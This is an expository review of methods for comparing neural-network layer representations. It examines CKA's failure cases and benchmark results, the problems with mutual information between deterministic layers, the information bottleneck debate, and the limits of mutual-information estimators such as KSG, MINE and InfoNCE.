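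CKA needs a baseline too unless it is debiased. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language-model representations, reports that uncorrected CKA rose after adding noise or shuffling the inputs so that they no longer corresponded.

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues switched to debiased CKA. They argue that in networks built to be equivariant, rotating the input can be taken to rotate or reflect the features, which leaves CKA unchanged. They assume that networks that learn equivariance from rotated training examples behave roughly the same way. On a point-cloud task, 1 − CKA was 0 for a network built to be equivariant, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained on rotated copies, 0.042 for one trained without them and 0.460 for an untrained one. This is the expected order, but it doesn't rule out that some networks learn an invertible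 rule that CKA would miss.

### Losses that barely change CKA

Schlesinger and colleagues also found a loss that barely affects CKA. They took a network built to be equivariant, for which the rule ρ(g) is known, and rotated 256 images of handwritten digits by about 115°. They then directly measured how far the network's features were from those the rule predicts. Next, they subsampled the feature grid, keeping only some of its points. This discards fine detail, but blurring the grid first reduces the damage.

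| Condition | Equivariance error | Linear CKA | CKA, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.134 | 0.9994 | 0.072 |
| Subsampled | 0.217 | 0.9995 | 0.073 |
| Blurred, then subsampled | 0.153 | 0.9989 | 0.043 |

Subsampling raised the error by 62% and blurring undid most of that increase, yet CKA was slightly highest in the most damaged condition. CKA was low in the shuffled comparisons, so it isn't high for everything. But its scores varied too little across conditions to reflect the damage, which shifts every feature a little but barely changes the similarities between images. The error is measured as a distance rather than in bits, so the experiment doesn't show how much mutual information subsampling removed.

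Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, had already given an example of information loss that clearly matters for a task. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable by a given measure once it was larger than the difference, on that measure, between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

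| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA registered a change.

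The cause is the squared variances in CKA's formula. Comparing a layer with a copy that lacks some components gives

CKA = √( Σ λᵢ² over the components kept / Σ λᵢ² over all components ),

where λᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose one component has variance 10 and ten others have variance 1 each. Deleting the ten removes half of the total variance, but CKA only falls to √(100/110) ≈ 0.95.

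PWCCA, which did best on this test, failed Ding and colleagues' other test. They expected the same layer in two BERT models with different seeds to be more similar than distant layers within one model. But the PWCCA distance between the two models' seventh layers was greater than the distance from layer 7 of one model to any other layer of that model. The CKA distance between the two seventh layers was smaller than the distance between layers 7 and 4, or layers 7 and 10, of a single model.

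A later experiment in the same paper complicates this conclusion. Ding and colleagues tested 100 BERT models, which differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning, on sentence pairs in which overlapping words suggest the wrong answer. Accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. CKA had the lowest rank correlation with the differences in accuracy, at 0.46, compared with 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. Some of the variation between seeds that had looked like noise therefore reflected differences in how the models behaved.

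### Low CKA with nothing lost

CKA can also collapse when a layer's activations change in a way that makes no difference to a classifier. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens if one copies a representation and moves some of the inputs' activation vectors in the copy, all by the same distance in the same direction. If the moved group doesn't land on the others, the change is invertible and leaves mutual information as it was. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

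ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √d.

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean activation in the centred original, and E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the activation vectors. The last factor contains d = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the activations occupy. When the other points are moved far enough, almost all of the variance in the copy is between the moved and unmoved points, so CKA depends on how much of the original geometry reflects the same division, which may be very little.

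Moving a single input can bring CKA close to 0. Because CKA centres the representations, it doesn't matter which of the two groups moves, so the formula also covers this case, with ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to 1/(n − 1). For 10,000 inputs, d = 25 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, CKA tends to 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 inputs have not moved relative to each other.

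Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial and real activations. They drew 10,000 points from each of two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away. Linear CKA and CKA with an RBF kernel of ordinary width both quickly dropped below 0.2. CKA with σ at 0.2 times the median distance was unaffected because it compares only close neighbours, but this kernel was the weakest of the three RBF kernels in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues moved one class of images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, while a single linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image had a similar effect, but only at much greater distances.

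They also trained a network towards chosen CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Pushing all the scores up reduced its accuracy from 85.9% to 85.5%, and pushing them all down reduced it to 85.4%. They could make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot with accuracy falling by well under one percentage point. In the network with raised scores, part of one class had moved away from everything else in the last hidden layer. This is the mechanism in the theorem, although the training objective hadn't specified how to change the scores. But accuracy is a weaker check than mutual information, and these networks may have gained or lost information irrelevant to the ten classes.

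High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. Their early layers had high CKA with each other, even though the filters looked nothing alike and the features were not equally useful to a linear probe. Mutual information would probably not have distinguished them either, since early layers tend to discard little information about the image, whether trained or not.

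Deliberate manipulation doesn't show how often such changes arise in practice, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. They cite one natural case, in which Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced the high CKA between the late layers of very large networks to a few dominant inputs. Davari and colleagues advise using several measures and being most careful with models whose training is unknown, such as downloaded pretrained models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a more general reason for care by proving that linear CKA can stay low even as the error in aligning two representations goes to zero. The proof uses a weaker definition of alignment that allows for features with unequal scales or duplicates.

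### How CKA does on newer benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tests 24 similarity measures in six ways, on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of the tests use networks that differ only in their random seed and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure gives higher similarity for networks trained in the same way than for networks trained differently, for example on correct and on random labels. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get farther apart. Mutual information is not among the 24 measures, so the benchmark can't show whether it is better or worse than CKA.

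No measure did well throughout. Linear CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. Its scores for two of the models show how uneven it is:

| Test | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Grouping by randomness of labels | 0.59 | 1.00 |
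| Grouping by reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Grouping by training augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The grouping scores are areas under a precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. On photographs, the best measure overall was Jaccard similarity, which counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. Moving a group of points together, as Davari did, hardly affects this count because the points keep their neighbours.

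CKA's weak results on accuracy may come partly from comparing only one layer per network. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) converted each layer's table of similarities between inputs into a table of probabilities for a random walk between them. They then multiplied the tables of several layers together and applied CKA to the products. Combining layers raised the correlation with differences in accuracy from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.17 for ResNet18. Ding and colleagues had found that no measure could predict which BERT models would fail on unusual sentences, and had left this test as a challenge. Combining layers raised the rank correlation on this test from 0.23 to 0.41 for sentences with antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for sentences with numbers. The best choice of layers differed between tests, which makes the gains harder to carry over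 to a new problem.

### What a layer encodes and how

CKA's sensitivity to geometry is a fault when the goal is to compare what two layers encode. Networks A and B distinguish exactly the same inputs, as do the Laplacian's outputs before and after relabelling, so a CKA score near zero is wrong for both pairs.

The same sensitivity is useful for comparing how representations encode information, because later layers have to work with the activations as they are. According to *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree, averaged over a range of decoding tasks. For A and B that average is zero, because no linear function of one unit correlates with any linear function of the other.

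But this result does not resolve the problems found in the earlier tests, since Ding's probe and Davari's classifier were both linear. In Ding's test, CKA stayed high while the probe's accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. In Davari's, CKA fell almost to zero even though the same classifier kept working on both versions. An average over many tasks can hide what happens on the one task a researcher cares about, especially if that task depends on directions with little variance. A low CKA is therefore only weak evidence that a later layer would have trouble using the information.

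Different kinds of networks seem to differ more in the geometry of their representations than in the information those representations contain. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tested which measures could separate families of vision models, including networks of similar design trained with and without labels. Measures that depend on geometry or on the tuning of individual units separated the families best. Measures of the information that a linear map can extract were much worse at this, possibly because different families make similar information available but arrange it differently. If so, a geometric measure would be the right tool for telling the families apart, but it would understate how much they have in common. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also found that stricter measures separate families better, but points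 out that the test assumes families ought to differ. If two families had converged on the same representation, a measure that correctly reported this would score worse on the test.

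## Is the mutual information between two deterministic layers meaningful?

Kornblith and colleagues wrote that they did not believe mutual information to be useful for comparing representations, for two reasons. First, by the inequality discussed earlier, two layers cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the input. Second, in an invertible network, where one can recover the input exactly from any layer, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input.

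The inequality may look harmless, since any measure of overlap should have a ceiling. But it makes raw mutual information useless for matching layers. Let A₅ be the fifth layer of one network, and B₁ and B₅ the first and fifth layers of another. The second network computes B₅ from B₁, so

I(A₅;B₅) ≤ I(A₅;B₁).

A search for the best match to A₅ would therefore always return the first layer, or a tie. NMI can correct this if B₁ has more entropy than B₅, because it divides by the entropies. But if no layer loses any information, every NMI is 1, so the layers still tie. This happens in invertible networks and is also common in ordinary ones.

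### Infinite, constant or informative

Suppose the inputs and the activations both vary continuously. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, write the mutual information between a layer's activations h and the input X as H(h) − H(h|X). Once we know the input, h has a single exact value, so its density is an infinitely narrow spike with a continuous entropy of minus infinity. The mutual information is therefore infinite. Intuitively, each decimal digit of a number adds about 3.3 bits, and a real number has infinitely many digits.

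The mutual information between two layers is also infinite if an invertible map connects them, because one layer then fixes the exact values of the other. In the Gaussian formula, ρ is 1, so −½ ln(1 − ρ²) is infinite. Two layers can also have infinite mutual information when they share only some of their information. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent continuous features, a layer that holds x₁ and x₂ has infinite mutual information with one that holds x₁ and x₃, just as it has with a copy of itself.

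In practice, researchers use a finite dataset and treat its n inputs as equally likely. This makes the mutual information finite but often constant. If layer A gives every input its own pattern and so does layer B, then H(A), H(B) and H(A,B) are all log n, and

I(A;B) = log n + log n − log n = log n.

With 10,000 inputs, the mutual information is 13.3 bits, or 9.21 nats. The normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1 and the variation of information (VI) is 0. Doubling the dataset adds one bit to the mutual information, and nothing about the networks changes the result.

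Two untrained networks also get the same perfect score as two trained ones. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the activation function is strictly increasing, almost every choice of weights gives distinct inputs distinct activations. One such function is tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Having fewer neurons in later layers doesn't lower the score, as *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) points out, because a network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few activations. Pairing the inputs at random also gives a perfect score, as it did for the unfiltered 16-bit images.

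Computers store activations with limited precision, but that precision is too high to change the mutual information much. Saxe and colleagues calculated the information at full machine precision for a small network with 4,096 inputs. In most layers it stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues used a much coarser measure, recording only whether each activation was above zero, on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For 10,000 images, the hidden layers still held about ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats at every stage of training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible on-off patterns, so two images rarely get the same one.

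Mutual information becomes informative when layers merge inputs by giving several of them exactly the same activations. Layers A and B of the picture example do this, as do the final decisions of two ten-class classifiers. On 10,000 images, these decisions share at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the actual amount depends on how consistently one classifier's decisions predict the other's.

Hidden layers can merge inputs too, for example if they use ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero. But two inputs merge only if every neuron in the layer gives the same output for both, which becomes less likely as the layer gets wider. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, measured how often this happens by training networks that round their activations to 8 bits as they run, so that the mutual information can be computed exactly. On MNIST, a ReLU network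 that narrowed to two neurons lost enough information for the analysis to be informative, but it reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95%, but in these, mutual information distinguished only the last layer from the rest. Mutual information is therefore least likely to be informative for wide hidden layers, which researchers usually want to compare.

Even when layers merge inputs, mutual information doesn't depend on how far apart the remaining patterns are. It stays constant while the weights change slightly, then jumps when two inputs merge or separate.

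### What the information bottleneck studies measured

Researchers ran into the same difficulty when they used mutual information to study training. Tishby and Zaslavsky had proposed in 2015 that a network should act as an information bottleneck, gradually discarding whatever in its input doesn't help predict the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the idea on a small tanh network that classified 4,096 binary inputs into two classes. During training, they tracked the information each layer T had about the input, I(X;T), and about the label, I(T;Y). Both rose at first, and then I(X;T) fell. They called this fall "compression" and conjectured that it helped networks to generalize.

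Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and computed the entropy of the resulting patterns, so that the mutual information could change during training. Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same two phases, fitting followed by compression. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins, the ReLU layers no longer showed compression.

They explained the difference with a single neuron that computes h = tanh(wX), where X is a standard Gaussian input. With 30 bins, the measured information is about 2.6 bits when w is 0.1, 4.9 bits when it is 1, and 1.2 bits when it is 100. With a small weight, the activations stay near zero and fill few bins. With a very large weight, nearly all of them fall into the two outermost bins, close to −1 or 1. The true mutual information is infinite in all three cases. Since weights usually grow during training,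 a tanh neuron can show compression without losing any information. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins as the weight grows.

Saxe and colleagues then spaced the bins evenly over the input to the tanh function instead of its output. This put many narrow bins near −1 and 1, where the original method had only one at each end. Compression disappeared from most layers, although the network and its training had not changed.

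According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU layers. A better estimator could not have settled the dispute, because the mutual information it would estimate is infinite or constant. Saxe and colleagues made this clear with linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly only after assuming a certain amount of noise.

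Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned values measure how tightly the inputs' activations cluster. In a tanh network with a fixed dataset, I(X;T) cannot change during training, so any reported change must come from the binning. The entropy of the binned patterns is high when the activations are spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. Activations for inputs of the same class move closer together as a network learns, so the reported fall reflects a real change in geometry rather than a loss of information. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv's later dissertation, also describes this work as clarifying the geometric effects behind compression.

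Lorenzen and colleagues' 8-bit networks can actually lose information, because each layer passes only rounded activations to the next. With the original 4,096 inputs, the output layer compressed whether the hidden layers used tanh or ReLU, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh network. Binning therefore did not create the whole effect, but the critics were right that compression is not general. Networks rounded to 4 bits gave results closer to the binned ones, with information loss in more layers, but they also fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse binning discards details that the original networks were using.

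### Four ways to get a finite answer

Each remedy replaces the original question with a different one and requires the researcher to choose something that the networks do not determine.

| Remedy | What the number then measures | What has to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Round the activations after training | How far two groupings of the inputs into cells agree | Width and position of the bins |
| Add noise for the analysis | What the layers share at a limited resolution | Level and shape of the noise |
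| Use networks with noise built in | What the layers share when the networks actually run | Noise level in training |
| Limit the decoder | What a certain kind of predictor can extract | The kind of predictor |

Rounding is the simplest method, but the choice of bins can determine the result. A layer with d neurons and m bins per neuron has an entropy of at most d log m. With very few bins, inputs that the network treats differently share a cell, while with many bins or many neurons, every input gets its own cell again and the score returns to log n. Comparing neurons one at a time, as Li and colleagues did in 2015, avoids this because a single neuron with 30 bins holds at most 4.9 bits. But it brings back the problem of matching neurons and misses information that several neurons hold only jointly.

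Rounding after training can also break the data processing inequality. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.01 for half of the inputs and 0.02 for the other half, and the next layer multiplies it by 50. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, 0.01 and 0.02 share a bin and carry 0 bits. After the multiplication, 0.5 and 1 fall into different bins and carry 1 bit, so the measured information increases from one layer to the next, which the inequality forbids. Lorenzen and colleagues saw such a violation in the ReLU network when they used 30 bins.

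Adding noise for the analysis replaces the activations h with h + Z, where Z is usually Gaussian and independent of everything else. Two inputs then count as different only to the extent that their noisy activations can be told apart. This removes the invariance to re-encoding that made mutual information attractive. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a linear network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Making w₁ ten times larger and w₂ ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. But if two identical copies of this network receive the same standard Gaussian input, and independent noise of variance 1 is added to each hidden layer, the Gaussian formula gives a mutual information between the hidden layers of 0.21 bits when w₁ is 1 and 2.83 bits when w₁ is 10.

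If the added noise is equal in every direction, rotating a layer doesn't change the score, but stretching it does. Even multiplying all the activations by one number changes the score, unless the noise is scaled with them. In this respect the score behaves like linear HSIC, or like CKA if the noise is scaled. Adding noise to avoid infinite values therefore makes the score depend on geometry again, although it still captures nonlinear relationships.

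*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) defends binning activations or adding noise to them after the fact. It treats the binned or noisy version as a second model with finite mutual information and uses that model to study the original. Its argument accounts for how much the loss can change when the activations change. This suggests checking a comparison of two networks by running each network's later layers on its binned or noisy activations. If accuracy falls sharply, the mutual information score describes modified networks that behave differently from the originals.

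Building the noise into the network removes most of these objections. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use. Each layer then receives the noisy output of the one before it, so the data processing inequality holds, and re-encoding that noisy output makes no difference. Their MNIST networks averaged 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. At low noise, the representations stayed similar to those of the network without noise.

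The noise level still affects the findings. Goldfeld and colleagues trained one tanh neuron to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. With little noise, the information rose as the four activations moved apart, then fell in two steps as the three in the same class merged. With more noise, these three were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose. They sometimes used more noise than was best for accuracy, because their estimator needs more samples when the noise is low. The remedy also cannot be applied to a deterministic network that is already trained. Lorenzen and colleagues consider noisy networks too different from deterministic ones for the results to carry over directly, though the similarity at low noise counts against this.

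Limiting the decoder leaves the activations unchanged and measures how well a particular kind of predictor, such as a linear one, can recover one variable from another. This quantity is called usable information, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* notes that it becomes ordinary mutual information when the predictor is unrestricted. In the four-input example, a linear predictor recovers none of the 2 bits that networks A and B share, while one that can memorize a separate answer for each input recovers both. Given 10,000 inputs with distinct activations, the memorizing predictor would recover all 13.3 bits from any network, trained or not.

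## How is mutual information between layers estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

After choosing bins or noise to make the mutual information finite, a researcher still has to estimate it from a limited sample. The data are N pairs of activation vectors, one from layer A and one from layer B for each input, but mutual information depends on the whole joint distribution. Every estimator therefore needs some assumption about how the sample relates to that distribution, and most of these assumptions become less accurate as layers get wider.

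To compare the methods, suppose layers A and B each have 100 neurons with standard Gaussian activations, recorded on 10,000 inputs. Neuron i of A has a correlation of 0.9 with neuron i of B, and all other pairs of neurons are independent. By the Gaussian formula, the layers share −50 ln(1 − 0.81) ≈ 83 nats, or 0.83 nats per correlated pair.

### Counting, neighbours and correlations

The most direct method gives each layer's activation vector a label and counts how often the labels occur together. For one or two neurons, the label can be a bin. For a whole layer, a clustering algorithm such as k-means can sort the vectors into M groups. If n_ab inputs have label a in one layer and label b in the other, and n_a and n_b are the totals for each label, the estimate is

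Î(A;B) = Σ (n_ab/N) ln( N n_ab / (n_a n_b) ).

It cannot exceed ln M. With 100 clusters per layer, the test case would score at most 4.6 of its 83 nats.

Counting also gives positive estimates for unrelated layers, because chance makes some cells of the table fuller than others. If two such layers have M labels each and most cells hold several of the N inputs, the estimate averages about (M − 1)²/2N nats. With 10,000 inputs, this is 0.004 nats for ten labels. With 100 labels, the cells are too sparse for the formula, and the average is about 0.56 nats. With 1,000 labels, it is about 4.5 nats, out of a possible 6.9. The same effect raised the shuffled baseline in Schlesinger's experiment when the filters had thousands of distinct outputs.

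*Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a sample size that guarantees accurate counts, and this size grows with the number of cells. Suppose we want 95% confidence that the errors in the cell frequencies add up to at most 0.1. About 14,500 inputs are enough for two classifiers with ten classes each, but the guarantee requires 1.4 million for two layers with 100 clusters each.

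Kraskov and colleagues avoid fixed bins by using distances to nearby inputs. Their method, usually called KSG after its three authors, defines the joint distance between two inputs as the larger of their distances in A and in B. For each input, it finds the distance ε to the k-th nearest neighbour by this measure. It then counts how many inputs are closer than ε in A alone, n_A, and in B alone, n_B. The estimate is

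Î(A;B) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the layers are strongly dependent, inputs that are close in A are also close in B, so ε is small, the counts are low and the estimate is high. If they are independent, one has to go much farther to find an input that is close in both.

KSG assumes that the density hardly changes within the distance ε. This assumption fails in a wide layer, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rough calculation in which the number of inputs must be far larger than r to the power of the total number of neurons, where r is the ratio of each neuron's range to the width of the finest detail in the density. For two layers of 512 neurons,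 even r = 2 gives 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸. The paper also notes that traditional estimators often break down when the two variables together have more than about ten dimensions.

The KSG estimate also has a ceiling, ψ(N) − ψ(k), because n_A and n_B are always at least k − 1. For 10,000 inputs and k = 3, the ceiling is 8.3 nats. Comparing any layer with an exact copy of itself gives this value, provided no two inputs have the same activations.

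A Gaussian estimate, which inserts the measured covariances into the formula derived earlier from CCA, has no such ceiling. But chance correlations add up across neurons and make the estimate too high. For two Gaussian layers with d neurons each, the average excess is about d²/(2(N − d)) nats if N is much larger than d. In the test case this is only 0.5 nats, so the estimate would average 83.5. For two unrelated layers of 512 neurons, the estimate would be about 14 nats with the same number of inputs, and infinite with 1,024 or fewer.

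The larger risk is that the activations are not Gaussian. Abdelaleem and colleagues passed ten hidden variables through fixed random networks to produce two sets of 500 variables. The Gaussian estimate kept rising as they included more canonical correlations, because it counted many linear correlations arising from the same nonlinear relationship as separate information. The Gaussian estimate can therefore be too high, as it was here, or miss the mutual information entirely, as it did for u and u².

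### Kernel matrices and projections

Matrix-based Rényi entropy avoids estimating a density by starting from the kernel tables that CKA uses. With an RBF kernel, every diagonal entry of the table K is 1, so the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/N are non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. The entropy of order α is

S_α(K) = ln( Σ λᵢ^α ) / (1 − α).

A common choice is an α just above 1, which gives almost the same result as Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues. The joint entropy comes from multiplying the two layers' tables entry by entry, written K∘L, and the score is

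I_α = S_α(K) + S_α(L) − S_α(K∘L).

The picture example shows why this score resembles mutual information. Let the kernel be 1 if two pictures produce the same pattern and 0 otherwise. After normalization, the matrices for layers A and B each have four nonzero eigenvalues of 1/4, so each entropy is 2 bits. No two pictures match in both layers, so K∘L is the identity matrix, which has eight eigenvalues of 1/8 after normalization and an entropy of 3 bits. The score is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, the same as the mutual information.

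With an RBF kernel, the width σ plays the same role as the bin width. If σ is very small, no two inputs count as similar and every pair of layers scores ln N. If σ is very large, all inputs count as the same and the score is 0. When activations spread over many dimensions, most inputs are about equally far apart, so the score can go from one extreme to the other over a narrow range of σ. The score depends on the activations only through the distances between them, so stretching a layer changes it. It is better understood as a nonlinear measure related to CKA than as an estimate of mutual information.

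Sliced mutual information, which Goldfeld and Greenewald introduced in 2021, replaces one hard problem with many easy ones. It projects each layer onto a random direction, which leaves one number per layer for every input, estimates the mutual information between the two numbers, and averages over many pairs of directions:

SI(A;B) = average over θ and φ of I(θᵀA; φᵀB).

KSG works well on each of these one-dimensional problems. Max-sliced mutual information instead searches for the pair of directions with the highest mutual information. Both scores are zero only if the layers are independent, but neither estimates the ordinary mutual information. In the test case, two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the projections barely correlate, and the sliced score is about 0.004 nats. Even two identical layers of 100 independent Gaussian neurons would score only about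 0.005 nats. The max-sliced score is 0.83 nats, which is the mutual information between a single pair of neurons, and it would be the same if the other 99 pairs were unrelated.

Slicing also gives up some of the invariance discussed earlier. Rotating a layer doesn't affect the sliced score, but stretching it can, because that changes how much each neuron contributes to a random projection. The max-sliced score stays the same under any invertible linear map, because the search can find the corresponding direction afterwards. A nonlinear re-encoding can change either score.

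### The ceiling on InfoNCE

Other estimators train a neural network, called a critic, to tell matched pairs of activations from mismatched ones. The critic T takes one vector from each layer and returns a number. A bound due to Donsker and Varadhan holds for every critic with finite averages:

I(A;B) ≥ E_matched[T(a,b)] − ln E_mismatched[e^T(a,b)].

In a matched pair, a and b come from the same input, and in a mismatched pair, they come from two inputs drawn independently. The two sides are equal if T equals a constant plus the logarithm of the density ratio in the definition of mutual information. MINE trains T to maximize the right-hand side and uses the resulting value as the estimate.

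The second average is hard to estimate when the mutual information is large, because it then depends mostly on mismatched pairs that happen to look perfectly matched. In the test case, these pairs have a probability of roughly e⁻⁸³, so no dataset will contain one. Without them, the estimate is unstable and sometimes too high. A variant called SMILE limits T to a fixed range in this average, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces bias.

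InfoNCE is more stable. It takes a batch of K inputs and compares each vector from A with all K vectors from B:

Î(A;B) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln [ e^T(aᵢ,bᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ e^T(aᵢ,bⱼ) ) ].

The sum in the denominator includes the matched pair, j = i, so the denominator is at least e^T(aᵢ,bᵢ)/K and the fraction is at most K. The estimate therefore cannot exceed ln K, however good the critic is.

With batches of 1,024, InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed ln 1024 = 6.93 nats. Nine of the correlated pairs in the test case share 7.5 nats, so InfoNCE cannot distinguish layers that share nine such pairs from layers that share all 100. Raising the limit to the 83 nats shared by all 100 pairs would require batches of about 10³⁶ inputs.

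An estimate at the ceiling means only that the critic can almost always pick out the matching activation vector from K candidates. This may be easy even if neither network has been trained, provided the layers are deterministic and give every input its own activations. Larger batches make the task harder but require more computation, since a critic that processes both vectors together has to evaluate K² pairs.

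McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, tested these estimators on 128 correlated Gaussian pairs. They used batches of 128, for which the ceiling is 4.85 nats. NWJ in the table is another trained bound, which uses the exponential average instead of its logarithm.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
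|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

They chose each estimator's settings by how close the final estimate came to the true value, which is impossible with real layers because the true value is unknown. They also warn that MINE and NWJ were highly unstable, so the table shows these two at their best.

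The last row is their own method, which fits one probability model to B alone and another to B given A, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss overestimates an entropy, so the difference can err in either direction. Here the models were Gaussian, like the data, although logistic models did about as well. On pairs of related news articles, the method gave 120 bits. After shuffling the pairs, it gave −2.4 bits, which is close to the expected zero, although mutual information cannot be negative.

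### Why more data barely helps

The low ceilings are not just a flaw of these particular methods. McAllester and Stratos considered any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They proved that for N ≥ 50, such a procedure returns at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true value is. For 10,000 inputs, this is 23.4 nats. To guarantee 83 nats, one would need about 10¹⁷ inputs.

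The proof relies on the birthday problem. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either, so a guaranteed lower bound on it is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose a variable has an enormous number of rare outcomes. We can build a second variable that keeps the common outcomes but spreads the remaining probability evenly over a few multiples of N² rare ones. In N draws from either variable, a rare outcome is unlikely to occur twice, so the two samples look alike. The second variable has so few outcomes that its entropy is only about 2 ln N, and a guaranteed lower bound cannot exceed that value. Because the samples look alike, the bound cannot exceed it for the first variable either. The argument extends to continuous variables because binning can approximate their mutual information arbitrarily closely.

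*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information requires a number of samples exponential in the mutual information.

The theorem covers only lower bounds that hold with high confidence for every distribution. The Gaussian estimate of 83.5 nats does not contradict the theorem, because it is reliable only if the data are Gaussian. MINE and NWJ also exceeded the limit in the experiment above. They used 384,000 samples, for which the formula gives a limit of about 31 nats, so their estimates above this limit cannot have been guaranteed lower bounds.

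Mutual information can be hard to estimate accurately even under strong assumptions, such as that the data are Gaussian. For one Gaussian pair with a correlation of 1 − 10⁻⁶, the mutual information is 6.56 nats. A small error in this correlation changes the estimate by 500,000 times as much, so rounding in single-precision arithmetic can make the estimate inaccurate. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why estimates level off even on simple Gaussian data.

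### Tests on data with known mutual information

Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour estimators, trained bounds and a diffusion-based estimator called MINDE. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. MINDE measures how much better the model removes noise from one variable when it is also given the other, and adds up the improvement over all noise levels.

No method was best in every case. In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate than trained bounds, especially when mutual information was high, and needed far less computation. KSG did best with k = 1. Trained bounds worked with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but they could not measure high values at any sample size tested.

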